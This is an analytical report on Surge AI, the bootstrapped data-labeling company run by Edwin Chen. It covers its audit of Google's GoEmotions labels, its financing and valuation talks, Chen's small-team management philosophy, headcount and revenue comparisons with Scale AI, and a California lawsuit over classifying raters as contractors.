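Chen's complaint about bad labels appears in every version of the founding story, and in July 2022 Surge published a test of that complaint. It examined GoEmotions, a Google dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments, each labeled with one or more of 27 emotions or as neutral. Alon and Ko (2021) explained in *GoEmotions* that Google hoped such data would help build empathetic chatbots and detect harmful behavior online.

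Surge had trained a model on the dataset and noticed that the model performed badly. It then took 1,000 random comments and asked its own raters whether Google's label for each was reasonably accurate. Surge AI reported strong errors in 308 of them. The margin of error for a random sample of this size is about three percentage points, so chance can't explain the result.

Some of the errors in Google's dataset are obvious, such as labeling "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." as love and "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance. Others are debatable. Surge counted it as a mistake to label the joke "Hi dying, I'm dad!" as neutral rather than amusement, but a reader who doesn't find it funny might disagree.

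A comment's emotion often has no single right label. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski cites a comment from the same dataset, "Good because I've been waiting since September!", which five of Google's raters each labeled differently, from gratitude to admiration. Surge's question allowed for some of this disagreement, since a rater could accept a label as reasonable without preferring it. But Surge didn't report how many people judged each comment or how often they agreed, so it is unclear how many of the 308 were matters of opinion.

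Surge blamed Google for showing raters each comment without the discussion around it, and for using only English speakers from India, who might not know American slang or politics. The Next Web's *Scathing study exposes Google's harmful approach to AI development* (2022) put more weight on the missing context and argued that Google had given its raters an impossible task. Surge's check doesn't establish which choice did more harm. That would require showing the same comments to American and Indian raters, with and without the context.

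The check supports Chen's general complaint better than his original story. Most of the published examples look like honest misunderstandings, whereas the labels that had frustrated him were spam. The check also covers only one dataset, GoEmotions, which Surge investigated because a model trained on it had performed badly, so the 30% figure can't be generalized to other datasets. Calmcode's programming course *bad labels* offers some outside support for the finding about GoEmotions, since it uses the dataset to teach people how to find label errors.

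Surge had an obvious interest in the result. It used its own raters as judges and ended its post by inviting readers frustrated with their data to get in touch. A fairer test would have mixed Google's labels with new ones from Surge and asked outside raters to judge them without knowing the source of each. Surge reported no such comparison in the post, which is therefore much stronger evidence that Google's labels were bad than that Surge's were good.

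## Financing, team size and leadership philosophy

Surge had no investors in 2022, and it apparently still has none. Chen told Forbes that he started it with "a couple million" dollars saved during his decade at large technology companies. He owns about 75% of the company. Employees hold at least some of the rest, but no source gives a full breakdown. Forbes estimated in September 2025 that Surge was worth $24 billion, which would make Chen's share worth $18 billion. The $24 billion estimate is 20 times Surge's 2024 revenue, and nobody is known to have bought shares at that valuation.

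In interviews, Chen presents Surge's independence and small staff as matters of principle. The economics of the business also made both much easier.

### Growing without investors

Start-ups usually raise money because they have to spend for a long time before customers cover their costs. Surge's largest cost is its raters, nearly all of them contractors, and it pays them only when there is work to do. For example, if a customer pays $100,000 for a project that takes 2,000 hours, and raters earn $20 an hour, Surge owes the raters $40,000 and has $60,000 left for staff, software and profit.

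A data-labeling company mainly needs cash to pay raters before its customers pay their bills. At $20 an hour, $2 million pays for 100,000 hours of work, which is plenty when the founder wrote the first version of the software himself.

High prices helped too. Surge charged two to five times as much as Scale AI, its older and better-known rival, according to TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025). Contrary Research puts Surge's prices at 50% to ten times more than its competitors'. Surge publishes no prices, and ranges this wide probably cover very different kinds of work.

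Chen explained these prices to henrythe9th (2025) in *How Edwin Chen Built a $1B+ ARR AI Company in 5 years*. In his example, a ten-year-old can draw a box around a car about as well as Hemingway could, so a company that sells such boxes has to compete on price. Hemingway would write a much better poem, and fewer companies can supply that kind of work. Some customers have paid a great deal for it. Contrary Research reports that Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, and that an unplanned two-hour call with a Google researcher led to a contract that grew to more than $100 million a year.

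Chen says Surge has been profitable from nearly the first day. According to henrythe9th, two or three people were bringing in at least $10 million a year within 12 months of launch. Surge has not published financial accounts that would confirm either claim. The small team is plausible, since Surge's third employee joined only in 2021. Early profit is also plausible, because a company with a couple of million dollars and no investors can't lose money for long.

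### The 2025 funding talks

In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Some of Scale's largest customers, which compete with Meta, began to leave because they feared that Scale's work for them would reveal their research plans to Meta.

Vinn and Hu (2025), in *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*, reported for Reuters in July that Surge had hired advisers to raise up to $1 billion from outside investors at a valuation of more than $15 billion. The investors would buy new shares from the company and existing shares from employees. By July 30, Bloomberg had reported a valuation of at least $25 billion and named Andreessen Horowitz, Warburg Pincus and TPG as possible investors, according to *Surge AI in talks to raise $1 billion at $25 billion valuation* (2025). In September, Forbes put the valuation at $30 billion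 and noted that the round had not closed.

The deal probably never happened. Contrary Research found no announcement of a completed round by August 2026 and states that Surge has raised no outside capital. Sacra lists $1 billion of funding for 2025, but its text says only that Surge was "seeking" that amount, so the figure is most likely the target. Surge could have sold shares without announcing it, although a billion-dollar deal with several large investors would be hard to keep secret for a year.

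Chen would not confirm the talks. "Who knows what will happen in the future?" he told the magazine Inc., according to Benzinga's *Surge AI quietly hit 1B without outside money*. The talks were somewhat at odds with his 20VC interview that same July, in which he said many founders raise money so they can tell their friends and get a headline.

Letting employees sell shares is a better reason than that, but Surge may not have needed investors to do it. Chen had told henrythe9th that the company could use its profits to buy back shares or pay dividends. Issuing new shares is harder to reconcile with his views. He told Forbes that companies that raise too much money feel they have to spend it, and so hire too many people.

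### Chen's management principles

Chen believes that most people at large technology companies work on things that don't matter. In the Lenny's Podcast episode *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini*, he said he had always felt that his former employers "could fire 90% of the people" and move faster, because the best employees would have fewer distractions.

He gave a fuller argument in the 20VC interview, which Product Tapas' *The Anti-Silicon Valley Playbook* summarizes. In his view, managers want large teams for the status, so their staff spend 10–20% of their time interviewing candidates. The bigger teams then want internal tools to make them 5% more productive, and the company hires more people to build the tools. A company one-tenth the size would spend less time on interviews, meetings and progress reports.

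This is a believable account of how overhead grows, but it doesn't come close to justifying a 90% cut in staff. If interviews and meetings took up half of everyone's time, a company that abolished them could do the same work with half its staff. It could dismiss another 40% of the original staff only if most of the remaining work was useless. Chen's evidence for this is his own impression, and an engineer may not be well placed to judge the work of, say, the legal department.

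Chen also believes that some engineers are 100 times as productive as others. According to Product Tapas, he reaches that figure by multiplying their advantages: they may write code two to three times as fast, have ideas two to three times as good, work two to three times as hard and attend half or a third as many meetings. Those four factors multiply to between 16 and 81, so his figure also depends on a fifth, that some people have ideas others could never have. The factors also overlap, because someone who skips meetings gains time for coding, and Chen may be counting that time again as harder work.

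Chen's hiring follows from this belief. He would rather leave a job empty than fill it with someone merely good, and he sees no harm in going a year without growing the staff. He prefers candidates who suggest improvements to the product over those who ask how soon they can manage a large team. He might also ask them about linguistics or the novelist David Foster Wallace because, he told Forbes, Surge values creativity.

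Chen holds no routine one-to-one meetings. When recruits from Google or Facebook expect weekly ones, he asks whether they aren't already talking to their colleagues on Slack every day. He thinks people who save an important question for a scheduled meeting raise it too late. He does talk to employees individually, and sometimes stays on the phone with a researcher until three in the morning. Having no routine one-to-ones probably works well for confident people in a small company, but a junior employee with a complaint about a manager might never raise it without a regular private meeting.

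Long hours are also part of Chen's method. He takes urgent customer calls at two or three in the morning, and he praised the AI company xAI because its people will join a meeting at 11 at night. A team that works such hours can be smaller even if it is no better organized.

Chen tells new employees that quality matters most, and that they may miss a deadline or turn down a project to protect it. This policy is easier to follow without investors pressing for growth. But he also boasts that Surge can deliver 10,000 pieces of data within hours of a 3 a.m. call. No outside evidence shows how often Surge has refused work.

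### Selling without a sales team

Chen says Surge has no sales team, and for years the company sought little publicity. It relied on recommendations from researchers, who asked their new colleagues to use Surge when they changed AI labs or teams within a lab. Chen told Lenny's Podcast that this brought in customers who understood data and gave useful feedback, whereas publicity might have attracted people who had only heard of the company.

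Chen conceded that not raising money also made growth harder. Companies that raise money get free advertising, because investors post about them and newspapers report large funding rounds. Without that publicity, he said, Surge could succeed only with a product ten times better than its competitors' and with recommendations from researchers.

Surge still does a good deal of selling. Some of its researchers work closely with customers, showing them where their models trail competitors and designing data to close the gap. Chen tests new models himself and sends customers long analyses, often in the name of a data science team. A customer that learns its model is weak at legal reasoning, for example, has a reason to order legal data. Surge has given this work to people who understand the product, and they may well be more persuasive than a conventional sales call.

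Chen's dislike of self-promotion is only one explanation for the company's low profile. Surge recruits raters through a subsidiary, Data Annotation, whose website doesn't mention Surge. In 2023, Surge wouldn't say whether it owned Data Annotation and attributed its secrecy to customers' demands for confidentiality, according to Contrary Research. In 2025, Chen said the company had been too busy to discuss its work. He became much more visible that summer, when Scale's customers were looking for a new supplier and Surge was talking to investors.

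### How small the team is

Reported figures for Surge's staff size vary by source and by who is included. Lenny Rachitsky, host of Lenny's Podcast, said 60 to 70 people, and Chen replied that it was under 100 in 2024. 20VC's *Surge CEO & Co-Founder, Edwin Chen* (2025) gives 120. The table shows Surge's reported 2024 revenue of $1.2 billion divided by each figure, with Scale AI's revenue of $870 million for comparison.

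| Company and headcount | Source of headcount | 2024 revenue per head |
|---|---|---|
| Surge, 60–70 | Host of Lenny's Podcast | $17–20 million |
| Surge, under 100 | Chen, on Lenny's Podcast | More than $12 million |
| Surge, 110 | TBPN Digest, henrythe9th | $10.9 million |
| Surge, 120 | 20VC | $10.0 million |
| Surge, 130 full-time | Sacra | $9.2 million |
| Surge, 250 with part-timers and consultants | Forbes | $4.8 million |
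| Scale AI, about 1,000 | Contrary Research | $0.87 million |

Most of these headcounts are compatible. Surge could have had just under 100 employees in 2024 and 110 to 130 in mid-2025, plus another hundred or so part-timers and consultants. But Chen privately told henrythe9th that revenue was much more than $33 million per employee. That would require more than $3.6 billion in revenue with 110 employees, or at most 36 employees with $1.2 billion in revenue. No other source supports revenue that high or a headcount that low.

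Even the lowest of Surge's ratios of revenue to employees is more than five times Scale's, but these ratios are all misleading because the revenue includes the money Surge passes on to its raters, while the headcount excludes them. Surge doesn't disclose how much it pays the raters. If they received half of its 2024 revenue at an average of $25 an hour, they worked 24 million hours that year, equivalent to 12,000 people working full time. Revenue per full-time worker would then be about $100,000. If they received a quarter at the same hourly rate, it would be about $200,000. Both figures are ordinary for a business that sells skilled labor.

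The number of raters is even less certain than the number of employees. Forbes reports more than a million, a figure that Nguyen attributes to Chen's count, while Sacra estimates about 50,000. If a million people had shared all of Surge's 2024 revenue equally, each would have received $1,200, or about 48 hours' pay at $25 an hour. Most of them must therefore work very little, or have signed up and stopped. Sacra may be counting only active raters.

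The comparison with Scale is fairer in one respect, because Scale also leaves its many contractors out of its headcount. But Surge's higher prices raise its revenue per employee even if its staff handle no more work. With a headcount of 250, Surge's revenue per employee is 5.5 times Scale's. If its prices are two to five times as high, each employee handles about 1.1 to 2.8 times as much work. With a headcount of 110, the range is about 2.5 to 6. Surge's staff seem more productive than Scale's, but the gap is much smaller than the gap in revenue per employee.

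Profit would be a better measure, since it excludes what the company pays its raters. According to henrythe9th, Scale was losing $150 million a year while Surge was highly profitable. Surge has not published its profits.

### The contractors' lawsuit

In May 2025, the Clarkson Law Firm filed a proposed class action against Surge in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that the company misclassified raters as independent contractors rather than employees. In California, employees are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime pay, and meal and rest breaks, and independent contractors generally are not. Counsel for the raters called the alleged misclassification "wage theft on a massive scale." The suit names Chen as a defendant and alleges millions of dollars in unpaid wages.

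According to Sacra, the complaint also concerns unpaid training and tight time limits that reduce real hourly pay. Sacra gives Surge's rates as 30 to 40 cents per working minute, or $18 to $24 an hour. At the top rate, a rater who spent 20 minutes of each hour on unpaid training would earn $16 an hour, slightly less than California's 2025 minimum wage of $16.50.

Surge has called the suit "without merit." As of August 2026, Contrary Research described the case as ongoing, and no court is known to have ruled on the central claim. Surge pays more than much of the industry, though good hourly pay does not determine whether someone is an employee. Contrary Research reports that Data Annotation advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work in August 2026, compared with about $5 for workers in poorer countries at most competitors.

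If Surge loses the suit, it may have to pay benefits and payroll taxes for people it now pays only by the task. The suit relies on California law, so the direct cost would probably be limited to raters there, but workers elsewhere could bring similar claims. Contrary Research expects reclassification to remove most of the advantage Surge gets from using contractors. That advantage exists partly because the contractors bear the risk of falling orders, losing income as Surge's costs drop.

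### Whether other companies could copy it

Sacra attributes most of Surge's revenue to about 12 AI labs, or roughly $100 million each. A company with so few customers hardly needs a sales team, particularly when the customers' researchers know each other and often change employers. Surge could rely on recommendations from a few hundred researchers, but a company selling $50-a-month accounting software to dentists would need to reach far more people.

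These customers also had a lot of money to spend, much of it from investors. Anthropic, for example, was raising money at a valuation of more than $100 billion in July 2025, according to 20VC. Surge avoided venture capital itself but benefited from what its customers had raised.

Surge also benefited from good timing. It already had OpenAI and Anthropic as customers when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and demand for its work grew. Chen told 20VC that Meta's later purchase of a stake in Scale brought Surge a lot of new business. He couldn't have planned either event, but he could take advantage of both because he had started early and built a good reputation.

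Depending on so few customers is risky. Cohere, an AI company and early customer, moved its labeling in-house in 2023, and OpenAI dropped Surge in 2025 while keeping contracts with two of Surge's competitors, according to Contrary Research. The effect on revenue is unclear. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives revenue of $1.4 billion for 2025, which would be only 17% growth in a year when Scale's customers were looking for alternatives. Contrary Research later found that Surge had published no figure after 2024, so Moreau's number may be wrong.

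Surge's competitors provide a rough test of how much its success owes to Chen's principles. Mercor, founded in 2023, has raised $483 million from investors, and by mid-2026 its revenue was running at $2 billion a year before paying its contractors. micro1 raised only about $42 million, and its revenue grew from $100 million to $500 million a year in eight months. Companies in this business can apparently grow very fast with or without much outside money, which suggests that the contractor model and the labs' demand explain more of Surge's growth than its lack of one-to-one meetings.

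Surge may also have to hire more engineers for its newer products, or show that its small team can build software as efficiently as it manages raters. By August 2026 it was marketing simulated workplaces for training AI systems as its biggest product. These require more software than a set of labels does, and Surge now competes with specialists that have never run a labeling business.

According to Product Tapas, Chen thinks 90–95% of start-ups have no excuse for raising money before they have built and tested a first version, with exceptions for hardware and other products that are expensive to build. Other founders can follow this advice without a couple of million dollars in savings, and they can still raise money later if the product sells.
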